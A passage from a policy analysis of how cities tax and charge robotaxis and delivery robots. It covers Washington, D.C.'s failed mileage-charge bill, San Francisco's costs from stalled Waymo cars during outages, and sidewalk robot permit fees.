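| D.C. first bill (15 cents a mile) | $0.75 | $1.35 |
| D.C. ride-hailing tax (6% of fare) | $0.90 | $0.90 |
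| D.C. ride-hailing tax plus 15 cents a mile | $1.65 | $2.25 |

Adding the empty miles changes only the mileage charges. An operator that cut empty driving from 4 miles to 2 would save 30 cents a ride under the first D.C. bill and nothing under either fare tax.

The number of empty miles is uncertain because a longer ride doesn't necessarily mean a longer drive to the pickup. If the car drove 2.8 empty miles, Waymo's average per trip at the end of 2025, the charge under the first bill would be $1.17.

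### The District of Columbia's first bill

Washington, D.C., came close to having the first robotaxi mileage charge in a large American city. Its law allows companies to test autonomous cars only with a person inside who can take over, and it bars commercial service. On May 1, 2026, Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, and two colleagues introduced the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*, which would have changed that law and charged operators 15 cents a mile. In an accompanying letter, Allen wrote that the tax would encourage companies to reduce driving without passengers and avoid roundabout routes.

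The text did not explicitly limit the tax to miles driven inside the District, which could have caused disputes because many rides there cross into Virginia or Maryland. It required operators to report their mileage each quarter, split between carrying passengers or goods, driving to a pickup and everything else. The transportation department would have published the reports within five business days, so the public could have seen whether the tax was reducing empty driving.

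An operator would also have paid a $1 million application fee, with no refund if the District rejected the application, and another $5 million on approval. The permit would have lasted three years. Each operator could have run 200 cars at first, and more if the department approved its plan for parking, empty driving and fair service across the city. The plan would have had to name the licensed garages and lots where the cars would park and acknowledge the parking tax there. That tax would have covered some of the time cars spend waiting, which a mileage charge leaves out. Operators could not have launched an on-demand service before January 1, 2028.

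For a fleet of 200 cars, the initial permit would have cost more per mile than the mileage charge. At the California average of 46,675 miles a year per car, which already accounts for time off the road for charging and repairs, the fleet would cover about 28 million miles in three years. The $6 million permit would then cost 21 cents a mile, compared with 15 cents for the mileage charge. If the permit had started six months before the District allowed paid service, it would have cost about 26 cents a mile. Renewing it for another three years would have cost $1.5 million, or about 5 cents a mile.

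### The case for and against 15 cents

The council held its hearing on July 13. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that most of the support came from the industry, business groups and community groups. Companies still opposed the mileage charge, the 200-car limit and the wait until 2028. Business and community groups wanted to replace the mileage charge with a fee for each trip. As the table shows, a per-trip fee would have removed the incentive to cut empty driving, and that incentive was Allen's reason for charging by the mile.

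The Innovation Majority, a group that wants robotaxis in the District, supports mileage charges in principle but called this one exorbitant. The District's gasoline tax is about 1.4 cents a mile for an average car, so the robotaxi charge would have been about ten times what other drivers pay. States that have tried mileage charges for ordinary drivers have proposed 1 to 3 cents. The group warned that a high rate could discourage people on tight budgets from using robotaxis and lead operators to choose other cities. In that case, the District might collect less than it would from a lower rate.

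The comparison with the gasoline tax leaves out delay. The federal estimate of the cost of delay on urban interstates, 7.7 cents a mile, would be roughly 15 cents at today's prices, so Allen's rate was a plausible average for a busy city if every car paid it. But private drivers would have kept paying 1.4 cents, and a charge on robotaxis alone should be lower than the full cost of delay.

The limit on cars was also open to question. The Innovation Majority argued that a small fleet spread across the whole city would have to drive farther to reach each passenger. California's data gives this some support, since Waymo's drives to pickups became a smaller share of its mileage as its fleet grew. Allen's bill would therefore have limited total driving but made each ride less efficient. Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* added that 200 robotaxis could hardly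 affect congestion in a city with more than 300,000 registered vehicles.

Labor unions, ride-hailing drivers and some advocacy groups opposed the bill for other reasons, citing safety and concern for the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers. In his letter, Allen had acknowledged both concerns and mentioned robotaxis that stopped working in a power outage and one that passed a stopped school bus. He also argued that robotaxis could make the streets safer and improve service for people with disabilities.

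### The November revision

Allen released a new version on November 10. It cut the mileage charge to 7.5 cents, the application fee to $15,000 and the permit fee to $750 a car (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Each operator could still run up to 200 cars, but the city could have no more than 800 in total, and only a new law could raise either limit.

The change was very large for a fleet of 200 cars. The figures below cover three years at Waymo's California mileage, assuming the operator would pay the $750 once per car for a three-year permit.

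| | May bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Application and permit | $6,000,000 | $165,000 |
| Mileage charge | $4,200,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Total | $10,200,000 | $2,265,000 |
| Total per mile | 36 cents | 8 cents |

The revision also offered more to workers and disabled passengers. Ride-hailing drivers and the contractors who maintain robotaxis would have gained the right to organize and bargain collectively. Operators would have had to start adding wheelchair-accessible cars by 2032 and make them 20 percent of each fleet by 2034.

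The changes tightened some safety rules and loosened others. The transportation department could have ordered an operator to stop immediately if its cars posed an imminent threat. But if the department missed its deadline for deciding on an application, the operator would have received approval automatically. Before applying, a company would have needed 90 days and 75,000 miles of testing in the District without a driver. The first bill required 180 days and 250,000 miles but allowed a person in the car.

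### Why the committee rejected it

The committee killed the bill on November 12, two days after Allen released the revision (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The cost to operators probably had little to do with the decision, because Allen had just cut that cost by more than three quarters and the companies that complained about it wanted the District to allow robotaxis.

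Concerns about jobs seem to have contributed most to the bill's failure. In October, Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember and then the presumptive next mayor, called it "irresponsible" to rush the legalization of autonomous vehicles while the District faced a jobs crisis (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). Her view mattered more because the law could not take effect until the District had paid for it in an approved budget. Rogers replied to complaints about haste that paid rides were unlikely before 2028 even if the council passed the bill at once. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) also connects the failure with job losses and mentions public safety as a second concern.

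The cut in fees may even have weakened the bill's appeal to people worried about jobs. The first version would have given driver retraining half of the money left after the program's running costs, or as much as $5.1 million over three years from a 200-car fleet. The revision would have given it a quarter for the first three years, or less than $570,000 from the same fleet. Even 800 cars would have raised about $65 for each of the 35,000 gig workers. The right to organize may have been worth more to them, but it would not replace a lost job.

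Under the citywide limit of 800 robotaxis, the number of jobs at risk was modest. If each car did the work of one or two full-time drivers, the fleet would replace 800 to 1,600 drivers. More people than that would lose some income, because many gig workers drive part-time. Drivers also had reason to expect a later council to raise the limit once the service was popular.

Jobs are therefore the most likely main reason for the vote, followed by safety, with the level of the charges much less likely. This is an inference from who opposed the bill and what had changed by November, and individual members may have voted no for other reasons.

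### Large entry fees

The $6 million permit would have favored rich companies. Alphabet could have paid it easily. Over three years, the permit would have cost 21 cents a mile for a 200-car fleet that drove 28 million miles, and 86 cents a mile for a smaller company whose 50 cars drove 7 million. Sidley notes that a ride-hailing company with human drivers pays $5,500 in permit application fees, and that the robotaxi fees might have kept out "all but the most heavily capitalized companies."

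An entry fee also gives an operator no reason to drive less or avoid rush hour, because doing so doesn't get any of the money back. If the fee keeps competitors out, the companies that remain can charge higher fares. The November version removed almost all of this problem, because its fees came to 0.6 cents a mile for the large fleet and 0.75 cents for the small one.

### Stacked taxes

Neither the first bill's text nor Allen's letter made clear whether robotaxis would owe the mileage charge in addition to the District's 6 percent tax on ride-hailing. The bill required operators to follow existing ride-hailing rules, so the Innovation Majority concluded that they would probably owe both. It put the total at $1.65 for a 5-mile, $15 ride but left out the empty miles, which the bill also taxed. With 4 empty miles, the total is $2.25. The permit adds $1.93 at 21 cents a mile, bringing the operator's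 cost to $4.18, or 28 percent of the fare. The same trip with an Uber driver would incur only the 90-cent tax.

A robotaxi should pay somewhat more than an Uber if it drives more empty miles, but the difference should be much smaller than this. An Uber drives about 7.5 miles to provide a 5-mile ride, according to the Hunter College figures, so the 90 cents it pays comes to 12 cents a mile. A robotaxi that drove 9 miles and paid the same 90 cents would pay 10 cents a mile.

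The District could replace the fare tax with a charge of 12 cents a mile on both ride-hailing and robotaxis. The charge would still be about 90 cents for an Uber ride and would be $1.08 for a robotaxi ride, and either company could lower its bill by cutting empty miles. The charge would be harder to collect from ride-hailing drivers, who may use several apps at once and run errands between passengers. The District would have to decide which company owed the charge for a mile driven with two apps open.

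A city that keeps its fare tax and adds a mileage charge can still avoid the worst effects by adding up every tax, permit and fee for a typical ride, including its empty miles, and comparing the total with the charges on other cars for the same trip.

### Money for unrelated purposes

Cities and states often dedicate the money from these charges to a particular purpose. San Francisco takes 2 percent of its tax for administration and splits the rest equally between transit and street safety. By December 2024, SFCTA had committed $29.1 million to projects such as safer crossings, protected bike lanes and speed humps. These projects are reasonably connected to ride-hailing because they help people who use the same streets.

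Nevada's link between passenger taxes and road spending is much weaker. The first $5 million of these taxes in each two-year period goes to the state highway fund, and the rest goes to the general fund for any use. At a 3 percent rate, it takes about $167 million in fares to raise $5 million. The law requires officials to deposit the robotaxi tax under the same rule, but the rule lists only the taxes on other passenger services. A state that copies Nevada's wording should correct this omission.

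Promising the revenue to a particular program doesn't change how a charge affects driving, but it can distort the rate. The cost of retraining drivers depends on how many lose their jobs, which has little to do with how many miles a robotaxi drives on a crowded street. If a council sets the rate to cover retraining, it may charge far too much or too little for congestion. And if a mileage charge succeeds in getting operators to cut their empty miles, it will bring in less money, so a program that depends on it would lose funding.

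Still, these promises may help a tax or charge pass. San Francisco's tax narrowly got the two-thirds vote it needed, and some voters may have backed it because of what it would pay for. But the revenue can be too small for its purpose. With all 800 cars in service, the District's revised mileage charge would have raised about $2.8 million a year. Transit's half would have been $1.4 million before any deduction for running the program, less than 0.1 percent of the regional transit agency's annual operating spending.

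## Recovering the cost of emergencies and city staff time

Charges based on fares or miles don't reflect the cost of incidents. When a robotaxi stalls in front of a fire engine, the city pays firefighters to move it, and their time costs the same whether the car has driven 10 miles that day or 200.

A stalled driverless car may block a traffic lane or a bus. A dispatcher has to call the operator, police may have to direct traffic, and someone may have to tow the car. Between incidents, the city trains its emergency crews to handle driverless cars, answers complaints about them and employs people to deal with the companies. NACTO reports that cities usually pay for this work from their general funds and take staff away from other projects to do it.

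### The power outage of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company later told city supervisors that a surge in requests for remote help had slowed its responses to the cars and to emergency crews who called its hotline.

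Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. If so, Waymo could have prevented much of the trouble by planning and staffing for it, which strengthens the case for charging the company.

The fullest account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator that combines city records with figures from Waymo. Waymo had 829 cars in the outage area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, or about twice per car. That figure counts stops, though the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The car eventually drove on in 96 percent of cases, but someone had to retrieve it in at least 63.

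The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a city transit vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo so that more crews could get in.

Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Calls to 911 were about 40 percent above average that day, though most were unrelated to robotaxis. SFMTA believes its records miss many incidents because employees put helping people ahead of paperwork. It also says the effects of the stalled cars can be hard to separate from those of the outage.

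### The jams of July 4, 2026

Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, after the July 4 fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

Waymo was only partly to blame for the July 4th traffic problems in San Francisco. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that more people came than the city expected, and many drove. Uber sent a letter that pointed to obstructions by Waymo's cars, but Uber competes with Waymo. If the city wanted to recover its costs from that night, it should count only the hours its staff spent on stranded robotaxis, not the police overtime that the crowd would have required anyway.

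### What the city asked for

After the outage, San Francisco asked the state to make operators write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult the city about them and test them in joint exercises. It also wanted operators to disclose how many stoppages they had, where, and for how long. Waymo treats those details as confidential, so the city doesn't have them.

After July 4, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary. He cited reports that the manual overrides, which let emergency crews take control of a car, had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Lurie wanted operators to clear disabled cars from traffic lanes quickly, share data in real time and show that they could handle major events before expanding. "Prove it before you deploy it," he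 wrote, as quoted in *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie calls for tougher robotaxi rules* (Alvarez, 2026). Waymo replied that its cars had successfully served large events such as the World Cup and that it would keep working with the city.

The federal bill that Lurie later endorsed would require operators to run a live hotline around the clock. They would have two minutes to comply when emergency crews asked them to keep cars out of an area, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). These requirements would reduce the city's costs by preventing incidents, but they would not repay the city for incidents that still happened.

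### The county's permitting proposal

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes making a fleet's growth depend on its record. It sets out five stages, from testing with a safety driver to citywide paid service at all hours. In San Francisco, an operator could run about 170 cars in the driverless pilot and about 3,400 in the last stage. To advance, it would have to stay below limits on crashes, obstructions of emergency crews, unplanned stops and retrievals.

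The limits are placeholders, but they show how serious the outage was. The strictest one allows 200 retrievals per 100 million miles. Waymo drove 66.7 million miles in California in 2025, so this limit would have allowed it about 133 retrievals that year, and the outage alone led to at least 63.

The proposal also contains detailed counts of stops and retrievals, but these come from a simulation of an invented company called Omicron, not from San Francisco's record. The authority used made-up data because operators did not have to report enough real data to test the idea.

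San Francisco can't adopt this system by itself because the state issues the permits, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has gained some similar powers. In 2023, cars run by Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, blocked emergency crews. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the company's permit, so it worked with Cruise on a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet instead. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the DMV can order such a cut, or limit a fleet's hours, area or types of road. This gives an operator that wants to grow a strong reason to prevent stalls, but the city still has to pay for those that happen.

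### Why fines recover little

Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, worth $65,065, which would not pay for one full-time city employee. It received 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 came to $957,008, or about $620,000 a year.

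Even so, the tickets recover little of the cost of incidents, because they are fines for illegal parking that average about $115 and don't rise with the staff time an incident takes. If all 63 cars retrieved during the outage had received one, the city would have collected about $7,200.

Moving violations by robotaxis bring in no money. Police normally ticket the driver for an illegal turn, and a robotaxi has no driver. Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company instead. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can leave the notice with the car's registration papers, hand it to a company representative at the scene or send it to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's driving was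 dangerous.

The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what the company has to fix, a department spokesman told the Miami Herald. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the law sets no penalty for a notice, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their license. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department relies on companies to report their own violations. A company that fails to forward a notice can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

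The state's most serious threat is to restrict where a company can drive. On November 17, the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Losing the freeways could easily cost Waymo more than all its parking tickets, but cities receive none of that money.

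### Working out the fee

NACTO recommends that cities do a fee study to estimate what managing robotaxis costs them. The city multiplies the number of incidents in a year by the staff hours each one takes and the hourly cost of staff. It then adds the cost of training and administration, and divides the total by the number of cars or miles.

The example below is loosely based on San Francisco. The six incidents a day come from the Saturday before the outage, and the 42 incidents in each major disruption from the outage itself. The example allows an hour of staff time for an ordinary incident. Twenty minutes of that is the average length of the city's calls to Waymo, according to city data described in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026). The other 40 minutes and all the remaining figures are assumptions, including a cost of $120 an hour for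 wages, benefits and overhead.

| Cost | Calculation | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents | 6 a day × 365 days × 1 hour × $120 | $262,800 |
| Major disruptions | 2 a year × 42 incidents × 3 hours × $120 | $30,240 |
| Training | 1,500 police, fire and dispatch staff × 1 hour × $120 | $180,000 |
| Administration | 2 employees × $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | | $873,040 |

Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area. For 1,200 cars, the total is about $728 each, or 1.6 cents a mile if each car drives the statewide average of 46,675 miles a year.

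The fee per car depends as much on the number of cars as on the staff hours. Some of the 1,200 cars work mainly outside San Francisco. If the city divided its costs among only the 829 cars that were in the outage area, the fee would be $1,053 a car. A study should count only cars or miles in the city, and for that the city needs better data from operators than it has now.

A single Saturday in December is also weak evidence for a whole year. San Francisco could make a better estimate from its own records, because its dispatchers have had a separate category for driverless car incidents since 2024. The city would need to add to those records how many people responded to each incident and how long each of them spent.

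At the recent pace, Waymo's parking tickets would bring in about 70 percent of the total in this example. But the example leaves out what the city pays people to write and process those tickets. And if Waymo programmed its cars to park legally, the city would lose the ticket revenue even though the cars would still stall.

### An annual fee, a bill or a lawsuit

An annual fee suits training and administration, which cost about the same however many incidents there are. In the example, they come to $580,000, or $483 a car. San Francisco would probably need the state's permission to collect such a fee.

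An annual fee is a poor way to pay for the incidents themselves, because an operator that prevents one saves nothing that year. It can also be unfair when several companies share the cost. Suppose two operators have 600 cars each, and one causes 80 percent of the incidents. If they split the $293,040 cost equally, the other operator pays about $88,000 more than its own incidents cost.

Billing operators for each incident gives them a direct reason to prevent incidents. Many American cities already charge the owners of burglar alarms for repeated false alarms. A city could charge robotaxi operators by the minute, so they would also save money by answering their hotlines and clearing the street faster. The city should waive the bill when the operator is not at fault, as when activists disabled robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

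Billing only for staff time can produce a bill that is far too small. At $120 an hour, staff time on the 31 hotline calls during the outage cost San Francisco $312. That amount doesn't account for the risk of having dispatchers on hold during an emergency, or of an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

The same problem affects ordinary stalls. Suppose an operator could prevent half of the 2,190 ordinary stalls in the example by spending $300,000 a year on a response crew. It would avoid only $131,400 in bills, so it would not hire the crew. But if each stall also delays 60 people for 20 minutes, and their time is worth $20 an hour, the delay adds $400 per stall. Preventing 1,095 stalls would then save the city and its travelers about $569,000, well above the cost of the crew.

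In California, a fee can't include the cost of that delay, but a fine for breaking the law can exceed the city's costs. The legislature could therefore attach fines to the notices of noncompliance, with higher amounts for blocking an emergency vehicle. It would also have to decide who receives the money, since a fine paid to the state wouldn't repay the city.

Any charge for incidents gives operators a reason to hide them. California's new rules make that harder by requiring companies to tell the DMV when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, how long it stayed there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But companies have to report a stop only if someone must retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. By Waymo's figures, that could exclude up to 96 percent of the long stops during the outage. A city that billed from these reports would miss a car that blocked a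 bus for ten minutes and then drove away on its own.

Lawsuits are the least useful way to recover staff costs. In many states, a government can't sue for the ordinary cost of an emergency response unless a statute allows it. California has such a statute for drunk drivers, who can owe up to $12,000 for the response to an incident they cause. The state legislature could pass a similar statute for operators whose negligence ties up emergency crews.

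Liability works better for serious injuries than for minor delays. If a patient dies in a delayed ambulance, the family might win millions of dollars, so operators have a strong reason to avoid blocking ambulances. But the family would have to prove that the delay caused the death. A driver who loses 20 minutes behind a stalled robotaxi has too little at stake to sue.

The best combination is probably an annual fee for training and administration, a bill or fine for each incident, and liability for injuries. The bill or fine does the most to prevent everyday stalls, if it is large enough to make prevention worth paying for.

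### The operators' reply

Operators say they already do much of this work themselves. They have led training sessions for police and firefighters, which saves cities the cost of an instructor. But the city still pays its employees to attend, and that pay accounts for the entire $180,000 training cost in the example. NACTO also warns that these sessions will become unmanageable as more companies arrive, each with its own procedures.

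Waymo sends its own teams to retrieve cars, and city crews recorded moving them in only about four incidents during the outage. Since then, the company has adjusted its driving software, trained its hotline staff further and begun sorting problems by urgency. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo would not tell the supervisors how many remote workers it had per car or when it would have more. Without those figures, the city can't judge whether the company is ready for another outage.

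Billing for each incident would make this easier to settle. The city wouldn't need to know how many people Waymo employs, and if Waymo's changes reduce incidents, the company would pay less.

Operators can also point out that fewer crashes mean fewer calls for police and ambulances. A fee study could subtract those savings if the city had good local evidence of them. The savings would be a reason to lower the annual fee, but not to waive the bill for a stalled car, because an operator can both avoid crashes and keep its cars out of the way of fire engines.

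## Charging delivery robots for sidewalks

Delivery robot operators usually pay only a city permit fee to use the sidewalk. These fees have ranged from about $40 to about $1,600 a year per robot. To judge them, an official first needs to know how much a robot burdens other people on the sidewalk.

### Width, curb ramps and damage

Sidewalk robots mostly inconvenience people who walk or use wheelchairs. A two-foot-wide robot that keeps to one edge of a five-foot sidewalk leaves three feet, the minimum clear width for a wheelchair under federal accessibility standards. On a four-foot sidewalk it leaves two feet, so a wheelchair user has to turn back or wait for the robot to move.

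Kirkland, a suburb of Seattle, bans robots from sidewalks narrower than five feet. The city's *Regulation of Personal Delivery Devices* (2023) requires a robot that comes within 25 feet of a person to sound a signal and move to the right within five seconds. If it is on a curb ramp, it must get off within five seconds.

The rule on ramps matters because a blocked ramp can trap someone in the road. In 2019, a robot stopped on a curb ramp in Pittsburgh while Emily Ackerman, a graduate student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street toward it. The University of Pittsburgh paused the robot trials there.

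Ordinary delay is easier to price. Suppose a robot slows 60 people by one second each on its way to a customer and back. If their time is worth $20 an hour, the delivery costs them 33 cents. On a quiet residential street where it meets four people, the cost is about 2 cents. By the same method, holding someone up for 30 seconds at a blocked ramp would cost 17 cents, but that figure leaves out the danger of waiting in traffic. A city should therefore protect access with firm rules and penalties, and use charges for everyday crowding.

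Delivery robots hardly wear out the sidewalk. Kirkland limits them to 120 pounds before cargo, which is less than most adults weigh. But in Chicago, robots have broken bus shelters, and a man who tripped over a robot while trying to catch a bus needed stitches, according to Government Technology. The two companies there, Coco and Serve, reported a handful of safety incidents in 2025 over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk. Their permits require them to report injuries, according to CBS News, but injury counts don't include people who stepped into the street to get past a robot.

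Santa Monica has 50 to 100 delivery robots and seldom hears complaints about them, the manager of its program told Next City. That is some evidence that the robots cause little trouble, but many people who have to wait for one to pass probably never contact the city.

A fleet can also cause problems that a single robot can't. On August 31, 2026, several Coco robots bunched together on a Chicago sidewalk as they left their station. Coco blamed a deployment error that made the robots all change route at once, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

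The city also pays staff to issue permits, answer complaints and check that robots stay where they are allowed. Most of this cost doesn't depend on the number of deliveries, and a fee study like the one for robotaxis could estimate it.

### How bad sidewalks slow the robots

Camron Bridgford, a consultant who worked on a 2021 robot pilot in four cities, told Next City that missing sidewalks, poor curb ramps and a lack of maintenance were the biggest structural barriers. Researchers who studied early pilots concluded that the robots were not ready for permanent programs, according to Grocery Dive. Sidewalks have mostly not improved since then, although the robots have.

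City rules can make a bad sidewalk more expensive for an operator. In 2021, West Hollywood, California, barred robots from substandard sidewalks, according to WEHO Online (2024), so robots have to go around them. Coco's deliveries in the city averaged 0.84 miles in 2024, according to the City of West Hollywood (2024). If a missing ramp added 0.2 miles to each delivery, a robot that could otherwise make ten a day would make about eight.

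An operator would therefore gain from a new ramp and might be willing to pay for one. Next City found no way for an operator to do so directly. Even if there were a way, the operator would probably offer less than the ramp is worth, because its competitors and everyone else could use it for free.

### Four cities' charges

San Francisco's charge covered only testing. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) limited each company to three robots and the whole city to nine. A person had to stay within 30 feet of each robot, which was limited to 3 miles an hour. A 180-day permit cost $860 for one robot, $1,540 for two or $1,995 for three, according to SFBay's *SF sets fees for sidewalk delivery robot testing*. With two 90-day extensions at $1,465 each, a company with three robots would have paid $4,925 for 360 days.

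Kirkland charges a yearly right-of-way fee for each robot, and its public works director sets the amount. If a robot gets stuck, the operator normally has 30 minutes to collect it. The city charges the operator at least $1,500 each time city staff have to retrieve a robot. If sending a worker would cost the operator $50, this charge gives it a strong reason to send one quickly.

Los Angeles charges each operator $10,000 a year, or $20,000 if it has more than 50 robots, according to Pasadena Now. An operator therefore pays another $10,000 a year when it adds its 51st robot, and nothing more for any it adds after that. Serve has deployed 500 robots across 40 Los Angeles neighborhoods, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*. If the city's permit covers all of them, Serve pays an average of $40 a year per robot.

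West Hollywood adopted its current rules in December 2025 through *Ordinance No. 25-29*. Operators pay annual fees, penalties for blocking access or leaving the permitted area, and $4 per robot per day as a share of advertising revenue.

| Scheme | Yearly cost per robot |
|---|---|
| San Francisco tests, three robots | $1,642 |
| Kirkland | Amount set by the director, plus $1,500 or more per retrieval |
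| Los Angeles, fleet of 50 | $200 |
| Los Angeles, fleet of 500 | $40 |
| West Hollywood | $1,460 for advertising, plus the annual fee |

A per-robot fee encourages operators to keep their fleets small and busy. Los Angeles's flat fee does so only at the 51st robot, and it burdens small companies most.

Los Angeles is reconsidering its delivery robot fees. According to a September 2025 motion, the city had not reassessed them since it adopted the program (City of Los Angeles, 2025). The council's transportation committee backed a review that October (Los Angeles City Council, 2025). One idea under study is to charge for every trip, according to LAist's *Delivery bots*, and staff were due to present their findings later in 2026.

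### Advertising

Eunisses Hernandez, the Los Angeles councilmember who introduced the motion, also wants a fee on the advertisements that robots carry. In Chicago, a 2025 proposal to renew Coco's permit would have let its robots display other companies' ads, according to McDevitt in the Daily Line. Operators such as Serve already depend heavily on advertising.

An ad on a delivery robot is worth most where the most people will see it, which is also where the robot is most in the way. An operator could profit from sending a robot through a crowded shopping street even when nobody there had ordered anything, and a charge on deliveries would not apply to that trip.

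West Hollywood's $4 a day does cover it, but the amount is the same whether the robot spends an hour on a crowded street or the whole day. The fee is also called a share of revenue, but it doesn't change with revenue. The city gets 20% if a robot's ads earn $20 a day and 4% if they earn $100. A percentage fee would rise and fall with revenue, but the city would have to audit the company's advertising contracts. Carl Hansen, who runs government relations at Coco, told Next City that revenue sharing should be "right-sized".

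A city could instead charge by the hour on its busiest blocks, including time spent standing still, but it would have to define standing still carefully. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021) defines a robot as parked only after it has been inactive for more than an hour. A charge on standing time that used this definition would miss a robot that moved a few feet every 50 minutes.

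### Lessons from shared scooters

Shared electric scooters are the closest precedent. Companies began leaving them on American sidewalks in 2017, often without permission, and cities responded with permits, fleet caps and fees. Portland, Oregon, charged 25 cents a ride in its first pilot in 2018. Los Angeles first charged $20,000 a year for a permit plus $130 per scooter, and later replaced the per-scooter charge with a per-trip charge.

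In fiscal year 2024, operators' trip and permit fees covered about 19 percent of the cost of the Los Angeles program. The fees brought in $571,018, which was $2.49 million less than the program cost, according to a report published by the City of Los Angeles (2025). The transportation department proposed higher trip fees that would have raised $3.27 million if the number of trips had stayed the same.

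Delivery robots make far fewer trips than scooters, so a trip fee raises even less. From January through November 2024, Coco's robots made 2,100 trips in West Hollywood. Shared vehicles from Lime and Bird made 126,000 over the same months, according to a separate presentation by the City of West Hollywood (2024). A fee of 25 cents a trip would have raised $31,500 from Lime and Bird but only $525 from Coco, enough for a few hours of staff time. A small city that wants to recover its costs therefore needs a permit fee or a charge per robot.

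The bond in West Hollywood's bike-share rules is also worth copying. Operators paid 3 percent of each fare and posted a bond of $80 per device, according to the City of West Hollywood. The city could use the bond to remove bikes that a company left behind. A similar bond for delivery robots would pay to remove them if an operator went out of business.

### One robot under a flat fee and a trip fee

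The example below assumes that a robot makes 10 deliveries a day for 300 days, or 3,000 a year. It uses Los Angeles's flat fee and Portland's old scooter fee of 25 cents a trip. The two cost the same when

deliveries per robot = flat fee / (number of robots × trip fee)

| Fleet | Flat fee per robot | Flat fee per delivery | Deliveries per robot a year at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
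| 10 robots | $1,000 | 33 cents | 4,000 |
| 50 robots | $200 | 6.7 cents | 800 |
| 500 robots | $40 | 1.3 cents | 160 |

Under the trip fee, every operator pays $750 a robot. An operator with 10 robots pays $7,500 instead of $10,000, while one with 500 pays $375,000 instead of $20,000. Large operators are therefore likely to resist the change. The number of deliveries is assumed, but a 500-robot fleet would pay more under the trip fee even if each robot made one delivery a day.

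Compared with the earlier estimates of delay, 25 cents is a little low for a delivery on a crowded street and more than ten times too high for one on a quiet street. Los Angeles already varies its scooter fees by area and could do the same for robots.

Operators say the robots also keep cars off the road. Kelly Jones of Serve told the Glendale City Council that 20,000 robot deliveries meant 20,000 fewer car trips, according to Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. That would be true only if every order would otherwise have required its own car trip. Some would have gone by bicycle or shared a car with another order, and some customers would have walked to the restaurant.

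When a delivery robot replaces a car making a 1.7-mile round trip on crowded roads, it spares other drivers about 25 cents' worth of delay, at the federal rate adjusted to today's prices. That is nearly as much as the robot costs people on a busy sidewalk. But the drivers who benefit are often not the pedestrians who bear that cost. A wheelchair user stuck behind a robot, for example, gains little from faster traffic.

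### Can robots pay for sidewalk repair?

West Hollywood puts all its robot fees, fines and advertising payments into a special fund for accessibility improvements. A December 2025 city report estimated that the program could raise $40,000 to $80,000 a year, according to Next City. The advertising payment alone would raise that much if 27 to 55 robots were on the street every day. If a curb ramp costs $20,000, the fund could pay for two to four a year, which is useful in a city of less than two square miles.

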